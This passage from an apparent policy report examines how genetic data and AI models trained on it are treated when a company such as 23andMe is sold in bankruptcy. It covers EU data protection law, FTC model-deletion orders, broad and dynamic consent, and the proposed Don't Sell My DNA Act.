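A hospital can negotiate such a limit when it licenses its patients' data, but consumers who tick a box at sign-up can't, so a state or an ombudsman would have to ask for it during the sale.

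### When European law treats a model as personal data

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to it, and the buyer needs a legal basis for using it. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted at the Irish regulator's request, covers when a model contains personal data.

The board concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract that person's data from the weights or obtain it, intentionally or not, by querying the model. Regulators should consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

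That is a strict test for health models. A company could not rely on a low average risk, because a few patients may still be highly exposed, as Knolle and colleagues found. The board suggests that regulators look at whether the company used techniques such as differential privacy, how the number of weights compares with the amount of data, and how well the model withstood attacks. Withstanding one attack doesn't show that the model would resist others. A company that can't support its claim that the model is anonymous may breach the GDPR for that reason alone.

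A sale can change whether a model counts as anonymous, because it changes who has access to the model. The European Data Protection Board expects less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one. A buyer might publish the weights, or might already own another DNA database that makes it easier to identify people.

The opinion then considers models whose developers used personal data without a valid legal basis:

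| Who uses the model afterwards | Does it still contain personal data? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The company that built it | Yes | The regulator decides whether the original violation also makes the later use unlawful |
| A different company | Yes | The regulator examines both companies, and the new one must show that it checked how the model was built |
| Either company | No | The GDPR does not apply to the model itself, only to new personal data that the company puts into it |

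The second row matters most in a takeover. The buyer should ask where the training data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. This check should be more thorough when the risk to the people in the data is greater. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the board does not treat this declaration as conclusive.

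If the violation is serious, a regulator can fine the company, temporarily restrict use of the data, or order the company to delete some or all of it. It can also order the company to delete the model, but it must consider whether this is proportionate, given the harm, the cost and alternatives such as retraining. Italian law is stricter in that it bans the use of data that a company has processed unlawfully.

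The case in the last row of the table creates a perverse incentive. A company can train a model on data it had no right to use, make sure the model leaks none of it, and sell the model. A buyer that runs the model then has GDPR duties to the people it uses the model on, but not to those in the training data. Regulators can still act on the original training if they find out about it.

The opinion also answers fewer questions for a DNA company than for a chatbot company, because it discusses "legitimate interest" at length as a legal basis but deliberately leaves out the special rules for health and genetic data. A buyer of a genetic model that still contained personal data would have to meet those rules too.

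National regulators must take "utmost account" of the opinion, and the board can issue a binding decision if they disagree in a specific case, according to EDPB (2025). gdpr.blog.hu's *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024) sets out the view Hamburg's regulator argued in 2024, that large language models store no personal data, so people's rights cover a system's inputs and outputs but not the model itself. In July 2025 France's regulator, the CNIL, published guidance closer to the board's position, telling developers to analyze and document whether their models fall under the GDPR.

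Two months later, the EU Court of Justice gave buyers a possible counterargument in EDPS v SRB. Under that ruling, coded records may not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone, so a company that bought only a model's weights could argue that the model isn't personal data in its hands either. That argument would be much harder to make for a company that had also bought the customer database.

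### American model deletion orders

American law has no general test of this kind, but the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes ordered companies to destroy models they built with wrongly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. According to Mintz (2024), Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, argued that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm developed with it.

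| Company | Year of order | What it had to destroy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, political data | 2019 | Facebook users' data and any algorithms or equations derived from it | 10 days |
| Everalbum, photo storage | 2021 | Models developed with users' faces or other biometric data | 90 days |
| WW and Kurbo, weight-loss app | 2022 | Models developed with children's personal data | 90 days |
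| Rite Aid, pharmacies | 2024 | Photos and videos from its facial recognition system, and models derived from them | 45 days |

Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The FTC's *Final Order* also banned it from selling the data or anything derived from it. The company had to name everyone it had shared the data with and notify the commission before abandoning its business records. Britain's regulator still held some of the data, so the ten days for that part would begin when the company got it back. These terms suit a failing company well, but they are only useful if somebody is left to carry them out.

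The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum defines biometric information to include genetics, so similar wording could cover a model trained on customers' DNA. Everalbum stopped offering its photo app in 2020 and renamed itself Paravision. It told the commission in 2022 that it had deleted everything required and now trained its face recognition products only on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images bought abroad under contracts that required consent. In its compliance report, Paravision said its technology ranked among the best in the world.

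WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with data it had collected from children through Kurbo without proper parental consent. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the definition of these models, which covers those developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data. Under that definition, a company can't keep a model just because most of its training records were lawful.

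Rite Aid agreed to its FTC order while it was in Chapter 11 bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against a company, with an exception for governments using their regulatory powers. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) states that the case fell within this exception, although the settlement still needed the bankruptcy court's approval. Rite Aid also had to identify the third parties that had received the images or models, tell them to delete these, and demand written confirmation, but it could not force them to comply.

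The Federal Trade Commission's orders against Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Rite Aid bind the companies' "successors and assigns". This clearly covers a company that takes over the whole business, but a buyer of a single model might argue that it is neither. Everalbum had to report a sale within 14 days after it happened, by which time the buyer could already have the model's weights. It also had to report a bankruptcy within 14 days of filing, which would usually give the commission time to object before an auction.

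The legal basis for these orders is largely untested. Companies generally agree to them in settlements, where the commission can obtain terms that a court might not impose, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel. Cambridge Analytica neither settled nor defended itself.

The commission has become less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though all options remained available. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) cites settlements with OkCupid and Disney that required no deletion. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that a January 2025 executive order told agencies to reconsider actions taken under the previous administration's AI order. The AI Action Plan that followed in July 2025 called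 for a review of the commission's past orders, so that the commission could change those that "unduly burden" AI innovation.

Companies may still delete models without an order. Clarifai, a facial recognition company, received about 3 million OkCupid user photos in 2014 without the users' knowledge. After the OkCupid settlement, it deleted the photos and the models trained on them, although the commission had not accused it of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. By then the models were up to 12 years old.

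### Claims against a model after a bankruptcy sale

If a company trained a model on a customer's DNA without valid consent, then went bankrupt and sold the model free and clear, the customer's claim for money would almost certainly be against the bankruptcy estate, not the buyer. Courts have broadly interpreted the "interests" that such a sale can remove. In 2003, for example, a federal appeals court let American Airlines buy the assets of bankrupt TWA free of employees' discrimination claims. The seller's own promises about how it would use the model would probably not bind the buyer either, unless the purchase agreement or the court's order repeated them.

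Laws that apply to whoever holds the model are harder to remove, because they govern the buyer's own conduct. A customer could still ask a buyer covered by California's law to delete her personal information, but only if the model can output it. Most disease-prediction models probably don't reveal enough personal information for this to apply.

She may also have an argument if nobody told her about the sale. In 2016 another appeals court ruled that General Motors' bankruptcy sale could not block certain claims over faulty ignition switches, because the company had not properly notified the drivers. A former customer whose notice went to an old email address could argue the same, but she would first have to show that the model was trained on her genetic data.

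A regulator has a better chance if it acts before the sale, when it can ask the court to exclude the model. After the sale, it may be pursuing a company that no longer has the model. In July 2026 Judge Walsh let California continue to seek remedies other than money from 23andMe's old company, but the models had presumably gone to TTAM a year earlier.

### The case for letting models survive

Destroying a model can waste the contributions of people who wanted the research to continue. Most of 23andMe's customers agreed to research, and few of them would gain anything if a working model were destroyed when the company failed. If the original data is gone, nobody can rebuild the model. Creditors also lose when a valuable model is destroyed. In 23andMe's case, they were mainly victims of the data breach, and their compensation could have been reduced.

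*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, argues that model deletion is "often inappropriate". It distinguishes orders that respond to how a company built a model from those that respond to how it used one. If the harm comes from the use, banning that use may be enough. The order against Rite Aid required the company both to delete its models and to stop using facial recognition in its stores for five years.

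Paravision's survival suggests that deletion doesn't have to ruin a company, but Paravision could replace its users' photos with other images. A DNA company couldn't easily buy another 10 million genomes linked to survey answers. Still, cost alone is a poor reason to let a company keep a model, because the companies that took the most data would then be the safest from deletion.

Whether the company obtained the data lawfully is a better test. If people consented and the company simply ran out of money, deleting the model punishes nobody, and limiting how the buyer can use it protects people better. If the company deceived them, the model is part of what it gained by doing so, and the buyer should not be able to keep it. To apply this test, a regulator needs a record of the data used to train each model and the consent people gave for its use. Without that record, the regulator may have to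 choose between destroying every model the company made and leaving them all in use.

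## Broad consent

People usually join 23andMe's research program by agreeing to a single form when they register a DNA kit. They don't approve each study after that, and the sale to TTAM did not require anyone to ask for their consent again. Many large collections of health data depend on this kind of broad consent.

### The Common Rule's version

The most exact definition is in the Common Rule, the US regulation that protects people in research that federal agencies conduct or fund. A revision published in January 2017, known as the 2018 Requirements, lets researchers ask for broad consent instead of consent to a particular study. They may do so only to store identifiable information or samples and reuse them in later research. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), they must tell people:

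- the foreseeable risks, and any benefits to them or to others;
- how far their records will stay confidential;
- that taking part is voluntary and they can stop at any time without penalty;
- what types of research may follow, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that researchers later do;
- what information or samples researchers might use or share, and what types of institution might use them;
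- how long researchers may keep and use the material, which can be indefinitely;
- that they won't hear about specific studies and might have refused some of them, unless the researchers plan to give details;
- that they may not get their own results, unless researchers will always disclose them;
- whom to contact with questions or about harm;
- where relevant, whether anyone may profit from their samples, whether they will get a share, and whether researchers might sequence their whole genome.

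An ethics board can't drop any of these items. If someone refuses, a board also can't later excuse researchers from needing her consent.

A patient's refusal still doesn't prevent every use of her record. An advisory committee to HHS, the US health department, explained in 2017 that the rule covers only identifiable material. If a patient says no, her hospital can remove her name and use the record for research. It can also keep the record with her name on it for purposes that don't count as research, such as improving its own services.

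The committee doubted that many institutions would use the new option, because they would have to track each person's consent or refusal for life. The University of Oregon cites this on its *Broad Consent* page as one reason it does not plan to offer the option. By then, biobanks, which store samples and data for many future studies, had used their own looser forms of broad consent for years. 23andMe also uses its own form, and a company that pays for its own research generally doesn't have to follow the Common Rule.

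### Why biobanks use it, and what critics object to

A biobank that asked 500,000 participants for consent to each of 1,000 studies would have to send half a billion requests. Some participants would have moved or died, and many others would not reply. The HHS committee warned that excluding everyone who did not reply would also make the data less representative, since people ignore such requests for many reasons besides objecting.

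The agencies that wrote the rule also argued that broad consent gives people more control than the usual alternative, a waiver of consent. Researchers can often ask an ethics board for a waiver, and then the people whose data they use never learn about the study or get a chance to refuse.

Supporters also rely on ethics review to make up for what participants don't know. Under the Common Rule, researchers can use broad consent for a new study only after a board checks that the study falls within what participants agreed to. Review at a company may be less frequent. 23andMe's main research form and its form for sharing individual records carry the same study number, 10044, which suggests that its outside board approved the whole program as one protocol.

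The main objection to broad consent is that nobody can judge studies that don't exist yet. The regulators partly concede this by requiring researchers to tell people that they might have refused some of the studies. In *Consent and its discontents*, Barn (2025) criticizes UK Biobank, the British collection of health and genetic data on half a million volunteers. Barn argues that its documents describe health research in terms of disease and treatment, which hides the full range of lawful uses, and that some approved projects have broken the terms on which people joined. Barn questions uses such as studies by insurers and by companies that sell DNA tests.

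Garner and Kim raise a different problem, which better information would not solve. They ask whether 23andMe and Ancestry exploit their customers, based on how each company divides the benefits and risks, and conclude that the companies' policies protect them too little. A customer may understand that a drug company will profit from her data and still get a poor deal.

### What 23andMe's form permits

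The version of 23andMe's American consent form online in January 2026 allows research into diseases and traits, treatments, human migration, and how people react to their own genetic results. Studies may use a customer's DNA data, survey answers and activity on the site. 23andMe names drug companies among its possible partners and sponsors, and says customers won't share in any profits. For studies on sensitive topics, it promises extra information so that people can decide whether to take part.

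The form covers most of the points on the Common Rule's list but omits the period for the research and the warning that customers might have refused some of the studies.

It also doesn't mention AI or machine learning. It describes researchers looking for patterns across many people, such as whether those with certain genetic factors are more likely to get cancer or diabetes. This fairly describes, in plain language, a polygenic score or the company's PRSformer model. A reasonable customer would probably expect 23andMe to build disease-prediction models, whatever it called them. She would be less likely to expect a model that generates new DNA sequences, or one that a later owner licenses to a life insurer.

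The form is also unclear about whether 23andMe may share a finished model. It lets the company give partners summaries of results that don't identify anyone, without asking customers again. 23andMe could argue that model weights are such a summary, since they contain no separate record for each person. That argument would be reasonable for a polygenic score built from a million people, but not for a model that had memorized records. 23andMe warns that someone who already had a customer's DNA data could compare it with published results and work out that she was in a study. This is membership inference, though the form doesn't use the term.

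Partners get a customer's individual records only if that customer accepts a second form, 23andMe's *Individual Data Sharing Consent*. Partners must sign an agreement not to identify people or pass the data on outside the approved project. 23andMe warns that a leak could affect a customer's chances of getting insurance, and that it can't take back data it has already shared.

Under the form's one clause on a change of owner, a customer's participation "could be terminated without your consent" if ownership of 23andMe is transferred. Ordinary consent forms have a similar clause listing the circumstances in which researchers may end someone's participation. A customer who read only this form would conclude that a sale might take her out of the research, but the research continued after the sale. The warning that a buyer could receive her data is in a separate document, the Privacy Statement.

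23andMe's help page *Research Participation and Consent* also explains that customers can't withdraw data that has already entered a study, even if the study is still running. The page doesn't specify when a study counts as new. If 23andMe retrains a model every year on fresh data, it could call each version a new study and exclude people who have withdrawn, or treat all the versions as one long study and keep using their data.

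*The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) traces the right to withdraw to the ethical codes that followed the Nuremberg trials. These codes dealt with experiments on people's bodies, where a participant can end the intervention by leaving. Leaving a database doesn't remove the copies and results that already exist.

A separate agreement, 23andMe's *Biobanking Consent Document*, covers saliva samples. It allows the company to keep and analyze them until the customer withdraws consent or closes her account.

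### UK Biobank's form

UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006) fits on one page. Volunteers read a leaflet, agreed to seven short statements on a touchscreen and signed.

| | 23andMe, US version, January 2026 | UK Biobank, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on diseases, traits, human history and reactions to genetic results | Health-related research |
| Companies | Named as possible partners and sponsors | Mentioned only indirectly, as in "commercial development of a new treatment" |
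| AI | No mention | No mention |
| New owner | Participation may end | No mention |
| After death | No mention | Use continues |
| Samples | Separate consent, which customers can withdraw | Volunteers give up all rights to them |
| Share of profits | None | None |
| Withdrawal | At any time, but only from new studies | At any time, without giving a reason |

UK Biobank's form is clearer about what happens after a participant dies, which 23andMe left open and the privacy ombudsman had to raise during the bankruptcy. It is vaguer about research by companies, which a volunteer in 2006 would have had to infer from the line about new treatments, though UK Biobank now tells participants that approved researchers may come from commercial organizations. The form used by NIHR BioResource, another British collection, states explicitly that companies may do some of the research.

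The form's wording gives Barn's complaint some support. An insurer's study of life expectancy could count as health-related research, but the form opens with UK Biobank's stated purpose of improving the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness and promoting health throughout society. A volunteer could reasonably have taken that as a limit on how the data would be used.

The oversight behind a broad consent can also change without participants agreeing again. In 2018 UK Biobank replaced its Ethics and Governance Council with a committee of its own board that advises the board on ethics. The same year, when the GDPR took effect, UK Biobank wrote to participants that they didn't need to do anything and that the basis of their participation had not changed. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) explains that the Authority's research ethics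 committees still examine British biobanks. So UK Biobank has an outside check that it neither runs nor hires, unlike an American company that pays a review board.

### What participants accept

Surveys suggest that Americans are fairly comfortable with broad consent but less comfortable with companies using their data. In *Public Opinion about the Importance of Privacy in Biobank Research* (2009), David Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 4,659 American adults about a proposed biobank. Of these, 48% preferred to consent once to all research that an oversight panel approved, and 42% preferred to consent to each project. Academic researchers could use the data of 92% of respondents, and industry researchers could use the data of 75%.

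Asking people in the abstract whether they want a choice may exaggerate how much it matters to them. *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research* (Saskia Sanderson and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 13,000 patients of American health systems each read about one of three biobanks. One let people choose among types of research and restricted access to the data. The others used broad consent, with either restricted or open access. About 66% were willing to join, regardless of which version they read. But only 16% of those invited answered, and people who ignore surveys may also be warier of biobanks.

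These surveys are older than the current demand for health data to train AI, and agreeing to a biobank is different from agreeing to its sale. The behavior of 23andMe's customers is better evidence on both companies and sales. According to the states' figures, at least 53% of the 8.9 million customers who had agreed to research and saliva storage had also let 23andMe share their individual records with outside partners, which may be drug companies. The true share is probably higher, because the count of those who agreed to sharing leaves out anyone who had not finished the main health survey. Customers made these choices during sign-up, so some may have clicked through without much thought.

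When the company went bankrupt, about 13% of customers deleted their accounts before the sale. At least that many objected, and possibly more, because the remaining 87% includes people who never heard about the sale or couldn't log in, as well as those who approved or didn't care.

In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese website offered de-identified UK Biobank data that included health records on all 500,000 participants. UK Biobank (2026) believes that nobody bought the data. It wrote to every participant so that they could decide whether to stay, and few had asked to withdraw by June. This suggests considerable loyalty to a charity doing public research, but it doesn't show that the same people would accept a commercial owner, which nobody had proposed.

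### When the company fails

Broad consent doesn't usually name one permanent owner, so it can pass to a successor without a change in wording. Under the Common Rule, the form must describe the types of institution that might use the material but need not name them. A nonprofit research institute that buys another's biobank would easily fit the description, but an advertising company would not and would need new consent or a waiver to do research the rule covers.

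A buyer could avoid this limit by removing names, which takes the research outside the Common Rule. The consent form can prevent this if the original researchers promised to stop using even de-identified data after a withdrawal. The HHS committee thought the researchers should honor such a promise. Whether a buyer must do so depends on the terms of the sale and privacy law.

The rule is less clear about people who refused. The regulation bars an ethics board from waiving their consent and makes no exception for other institutions. The committee recommended reading this more narrowly, so that a refusal binds only the researchers or institutions named in the request. An unrelated team could then ask its own board for a waiver. After an asset sale, a buyer might claim to be such a team, though the committee was not writing about sales and a board could easily reject the argument. A sale agreement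 should require the buyer to honor refusals as well as consents.

Ethics review doesn't transfer automatically in a sale, because the review board is a separate organization. 23andMe kept the same board. *Genome-wide association analysis and replication in 810,625 individuals with varicose veins*, a study from before the sale, names Ethical & Independent Review Services as the board that approved 23andMe's research, and the consent form online after the sale lists the same board under its new name, Salus IRB. A different buyer could have hired another board, or argued that its work was product development and needed no review. The 23andMe Research Institute (2025) also has a Privacy Advisory Board, but its role is to offer guidance.

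TTAM agreed to let customers opt out of research permanently and to limit future mergers, bankruptcy deals and sales of the data, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The limits on future sales matter because broad consent alone does not protect customers if the data is sold again. TTAM made these promises in negotiations, so customers of another failed company would get similar ones only if someone bargained for them.

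The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta (2025) wrote to TTAM on July 4, 2025, shortly before the sale closed. It understood from 23andMe's website that customers would be emailed a choice about the use of their data, including for research. The email seems to have been a chance to change an earlier answer. More than 11 million of about 13 million customers were still in the program a year later, so it is hard to believe that everyone had to opt in again.

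The form may also expand to cover more kinds of data. By July 2026 the European version of 23andMe's form listed data from outside sources, such as earlier studies, medical data and public records, which the American version had not included in January. 23andMe does not promise in either version to ask existing participants again when the wording changes. It does require people whose parents enrolled them as children to make their own choices when they log in as adults.

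Passing the old consent to a new owner protects people well when that owner does the same research under the same supervision. Participants who have died or can't be reached stay in studies they wanted to support, and the research continues, whereas in Sardinia it stopped. Reaching everyone is difficult even for a well-funded charity. UK Biobank's own review concluded that it had taken too long to contact participants after the 2026 incident and needed to obtain contact details for all of them.

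Broad consent protects volunteers poorly when the successor has different aims and the consent's wording is loose enough to cover them. A drug company or an insurer could plausibly do "health-related research" with data that volunteers gave to a public project. To stop this, volunteers would have to notice the change and withdraw, and the new owner could still use any data that had already entered its studies.

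If the company closes, customers may not even be able to withdraw their consent. 23andMe's customers change their research choices in their account settings, and its permission to keep their samples has no end date. Customers who can't log in, as happened at Atlas Biomed, can't withdraw a consent that may still be valid for whoever finds the data.

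## Dynamic consent and asking again at the time of a sale

With broad consent, a new owner can keep using data under a form that people signed years earlier. Dynamic consent lets people change their answers later through a website or app. It began in biobanking, and *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard account of how it works.

### Choices stored with the record

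A participant logs in to a page of settings, where she can agree to all research, ask the biobank to approach her about each study, or give different answers for different kinds of research. She can also choose how often she hears from researchers and pause messages if she becomes ill. Kaye and colleagues see this as compatible with broad consent, since participants can still choose broad consent in the settings.

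Her answers then have to reach whoever uses her data. Kaye and colleagues propose storing them in a machine-readable "sticky policy" that encryption binds to the data, so a laboratory that receives her record also receives her conditions. She could also withdraw from one kind of study and stay in the rest, whereas many biobanks only let people stay in everything or leave altogether.

A sticky policy only works if the software that opens the record checks it. Once someone has a decrypted copy, the policy can't control what they do with it, and the person it describes must rely on the recipient's contract and the law.

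### Checking the choices before a training run

A company may retrain the same model many times over several years, so it has to check people's choices before each run:

1. The company describes the run in the same terms as the settings, including its purpose, the data it needs and the kind of organization that will use the model.
2. The software reads each person's current answers and leaves out anyone whose answers don't allow the run. If someone has never answered a question about this kind of use, the software treats that as a refusal.
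3. The company saves a list of the records it used, with the date and the model version.
4. Before training the next version, the company reads the answers again instead of reusing the old list.

The second step needs a common vocabulary for permissions. The research network Australian Genomics based the questions in its consent platform, CTRL, on the Data Use Ontology, an international set of standard terms for what researchers may do with a dataset.

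If someone later refuses, the company can use the saved list to find which finished models used her record and would need retraining if it decides to remove it. The procedure also counts each new version of a model as a new study, a point that 23andMe's help page leaves open.

### What three working systems found

The CHRIS study, in a rural valley in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since it began in 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13,393 adults joined, above the target of 10,000. Participants answer twelve questions on a screen and can later change some of the answers online or by phone. Almost all let CHRIS share their coded data with research partners (99.7%) and through scientific databases (98.6%).

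Only 22 people changed any answer between 2011 and 2018. Half of the changes came within 18 days of joining, so some of these people may have been correcting their first answers.

RUDY, a British study of rare diseases of the bones, joints and blood vessels, had 566 participants by January 2017. When the researchers add a new option, they set everyone's answer to "no" until they change it. The software checks the answers each time a researcher requests data. When the study began letting participants' unaffected relatives join, asking everyone for consent again took two weeks, compared with an estimated six months by post (Teare, Hogg and colleagues, 2017, *The RUDY study*). But patients with rare diseases are unusually motivated, and a Japanese version of RUDY signed up only 23 people in two and a half years.

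Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of CTRL*, tested the Australian platform with people who were already in a study of inherited heart conditions. Only 91 of about 600 registered. Of those, 78% logged in just once, and nobody came back to change an answer. Most had asked for an alert whenever researchers shared their data. The team sent alerts to 50 people, none of whom logged in afterwards. Haas and colleagues ask how much money should go to such platforms if people rarely use them.

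These figures come from studies that did not change owners, so participants were probably less likely to change their answers. At 23andMe, 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts within three months of the company's bankruptcy filing. Study participants and 23andMe customers differ in many ways, but people do act when they learn that their data may go to someone else. People may most need to be able to change their answers in the few weeks around a sale, when the company is least able to let them do so.

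### When the company can't afford to ask

A consent platform needs developers, staff to answer questions and someone to keep the information up to date. CHRIS also runs a phone line for people who find the website difficult. A bankrupt company has little reason to pay for any of this unless doing so raises the sale price. If the buyer takes the data without the platform, it gets everyone's last saved answers, and participants can no longer change them. The same could happen at public and nonprofit biobanks, which *When genomics companies act as biobanks* notes are increasingly facing financial trouble and closure.

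The saved answers would still be more useful than broad consent. In CTRL, 80% of registered users let nonprofit organizations use their data for other research, but only 45% let companies do so. If a company bought the platform's data and followed these choices, it would have to leave out the data of more than half of these users, and it would know which ones without contacting anyone.

CHRIS also asks people to decide in advance what should happen to their data and samples if they die or lose the capacity to decide. About 86% chose to leave them available for research, 9% wanted them anonymized and 5% wanted them destroyed. A company could ask a similar question about its own sale or closure, though none of the twelve questions in CHRIS covers this. An advantage of asking early is that the company still has money and current addresses.

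Contact details go out of date quickly. Cote, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)*, tried to find 2,471 people who had given DNA to three lung cancer studies in Detroit up to ten years earlier. They wanted permission to put the data, without names, in a government database. They learned that 627 people had died, a high share because many had had lung cancer. Of the 1,833 people they then tried to reach:

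- 42% signed the new form;
- 37% could not be found;
- 14% agreed by phone but never returned the form;
- 5% refused;
- 2% were too ill to answer.

Nearly half of the phone records that described a conversation showed that the person had forgotten taking part in the original study.

Results vary greatly with how researchers ask and how well they have kept in touch. Cote and colleagues compare their results with those of Adult Changes in Thought (ACT), an American study of aging whose researchers still saw participants regularly. A Swiss hospital did much worse when it first asked former patients for permission to reuse their records, as Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023) describe in *REPRESENT*.

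| Who asked | People asked | How | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1,340 current participants | Letter and phone call, or in person | 86% |
| Detroit lung cancer studies | 1,833 former participants | Letter, then phone calls | 42% |
| Geneva University Hospitals | 44,819 recent patients | Letter only | 23% |

*Linking a Population Biobank with National Health Registries* reports that 41% to 57% of participants responded when Estonia's national biobank invited them back for another examination. The response rate was higher when the request came through medical professionals.

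23andMe's position was closer to Geneva's than to ACT's. Its customers had dealt with a website rather than a doctor, and The Record reported that millions had not logged in since June 2022. 23andMe could not have afforded to follow up letters with phone calls, as was done in Detroit. That work cost about $48 per person, or more than $600 million for 13 million customers, twice what TTAM paid for the whole company. Email costs far less but is easy to ignore.

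### The Don't Sell My DNA Act

At a Senate hearing in June 2025, Senator Dick Durbin asked 23andMe's interim chief executive, Joseph Selsavage, why the company wasn't seeking every customer's approval for the transfer to a new owner. Selsavage replied that customers had already consented when they signed up, and offered to take the suggestion back to his team, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. The privacy ombudsman recommended new consent, but the judge later approved the sale without requiring it.

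The U.S. Senate's *Don't Sell My DNA Act* (2025), S. 1916, would apply the central idea of dynamic consent to bankruptcy sales by requiring the company to ask for consent again at the time of the sale. John Cornyn, Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 22, 2025, and Ben Cline, Zoe Lofgren and Mark Harris introduced a House version, H.R. 4492, in July. Both bills went to the judiciary committees. That September, ABI Journal's *Legislative Update* (2025) described further progress as likely because both parties supported the idea, but neither committee had scheduled a vote. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *Don't Sell My DNA Act*, still listed the Senate bill as introduced. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

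The bill has four main parts.

The bill adds "genetic information" to the Bankruptcy Code's list of personally identifiable information, using the definition from the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. That definition covers a person's genetic tests, her relatives' genetic tests, and diseases her relatives have had. So a survey answer about her mother's breast cancer would count, but one about her own would not. Because the definition covers information, a buyer might argue that it excludes stored saliva that no laboratory has analyzed.

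The Code's definition would still cover only information that the individual gave the company to get a product or service. A seller might therefore argue that customers gave it only saliva and that its laboratory produced the genetic data, though a court would probably reject this as contrary to the bill's purpose. The definition would also still exclude data that a company had bought in an earlier bankruptcy.

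A court could not approve a sale, lease or other use of the data unless "all affected persons, including non-parties" had agreed in writing after the bankruptcy began. Companies therefore could not rely on a clause in the sign-up terms, or on choices people had made earlier on a consent platform, such as CHRIS participants' instructions for what should happen after their death. A customer who died before the filing could not agree, even if she had wanted the research to continue.

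If "all" is read literally, one person's refusal could block the whole sale. A court could avoid this by counting only the people whose data is being sold as affected. The company could then leave out the data of anyone who had refused or not replied.

The bill adds this rule to the branch of the Bankruptcy Code's privacy test where a court approves a sale after an ombudsman's review, not to the branch for sales that fit the company's own policy. 23andMe's policy allowed a sale, so a company with a similar policy could argue that the new rule didn't apply to it. But the rule covers every approval of a "use, sale, or lease", and its sponsors clearly meant it for cases like 23andMe's. A summary of the *Don't Sell My DNA Act* from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office describes consent as a general condition for selling genetic data in bankruptcy. Congress could remove the doubt by moving the rule.

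Each person whose genetic information is involved must receive "actual prior written notice", or the sale "shall not be considered final and valid". Under current law, a completed sale to a buyer acting in good faith is very hard to undo. This clause would give a customer who never received the emailed notice a strong argument that the sale of her data was invalid. A careful buyer would then refuse to take the records of anyone the seller couldn't reach. In Detroit, more than a third of living participants couldn't be reached.

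The company must delete genetic information that it does not sell, lease or otherwise dispose of under section 363. The current wording calls for methods "proscribed by the court", which means forbidden by it, though the drafters must have meant "prescribed". More seriously, the duty appears in a section that applies only to Chapter 11, so the trustee in a Chapter 7 liquidation could still abandon unsold records.

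The bill would apply to pending cases as well as new ones. A bill in the New York Assembly, A 7559, would go further. According to LegiList's *Relates to the protection of consumer genetic data in financial distress*, companies would have to delete genetic data when they got into financial distress or went bankrupt, and could not sell or keep using it without renewed consent. The bill was still in committee in January 2026. If it passed, it might not be enforceable in a bankruptcy, because section 363(l) can override such laws as well as contract terms, a problem a federal rule doesn't have.

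### Share sales, relatives and trained models

The bill changes only the Bankruptcy Code, so a solvent company's owners could sell their shares without asking customers. A bankruptcy sale like deCODE's in 2010 would probably not need consent either, because the bankrupt parent sold shares in a subsidiary and not genetic information. A company expecting financial trouble could put its database in a subsidiary and keep the subsidiary out of bankruptcy.

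The bill would probably have required consent for 23andMe's transfer of its data to NewCo, because the transfer was a section 363 sale of genetic information. This assumes a court accepted that the consent rule covered companies whose policies allowed a sale.

The reserve plan is a harder case because it involved no section 363 sale for customers to approve, yet the deletion clause covers all genetic information not sold or otherwise disposed of under that section. Read literally, the clause would have made 23andMe delete the whole database before TTAM took over. It could also make a healthy testing business delete its data when it only wanted to renegotiate its debts. A court might try to avoid this result, but a buyer would not want to depend on that.

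The bill's treatment of relatives is also unclear. In *Testimony of I. Glenn Cohen*, a statement to the Senate, Harvard law professor Cohen (2025) stresses that customers' tests expose relatives who never consented. "Non-parties" most likely means customers who aren't involved in the court case. But the definition the bill borrows treats a man's DNA test as genetic information about his daughter too, so she could claim to be an "affected person". If courts accepted that, no large sale could go ahead, because the company would need written consent from hundreds of millions of people. Courts would therefore almost certainly reject her claim, and relatives would have about as much protection as they have now.

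Trained models mostly fall outside the bill. A polygenic score isn't information about any one person's test. A model that could reproduce someone's DNA sequence might be covered, but the seller would probably deny that it could. A company could therefore train a model on everyone's records, sell the model without asking anyone, and delete the records. The bill would restrict uses of data that need the court's approval, but a company can generally carry on its ordinary business without approval, and a genetics company's ordinary business includes training models. To close this gap, Congress could require the seller to list its models and offer them only with the consent of the people in the training data, or after retraining them without the data of those who refused.

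### Creditors, collapsed deals and the alternative

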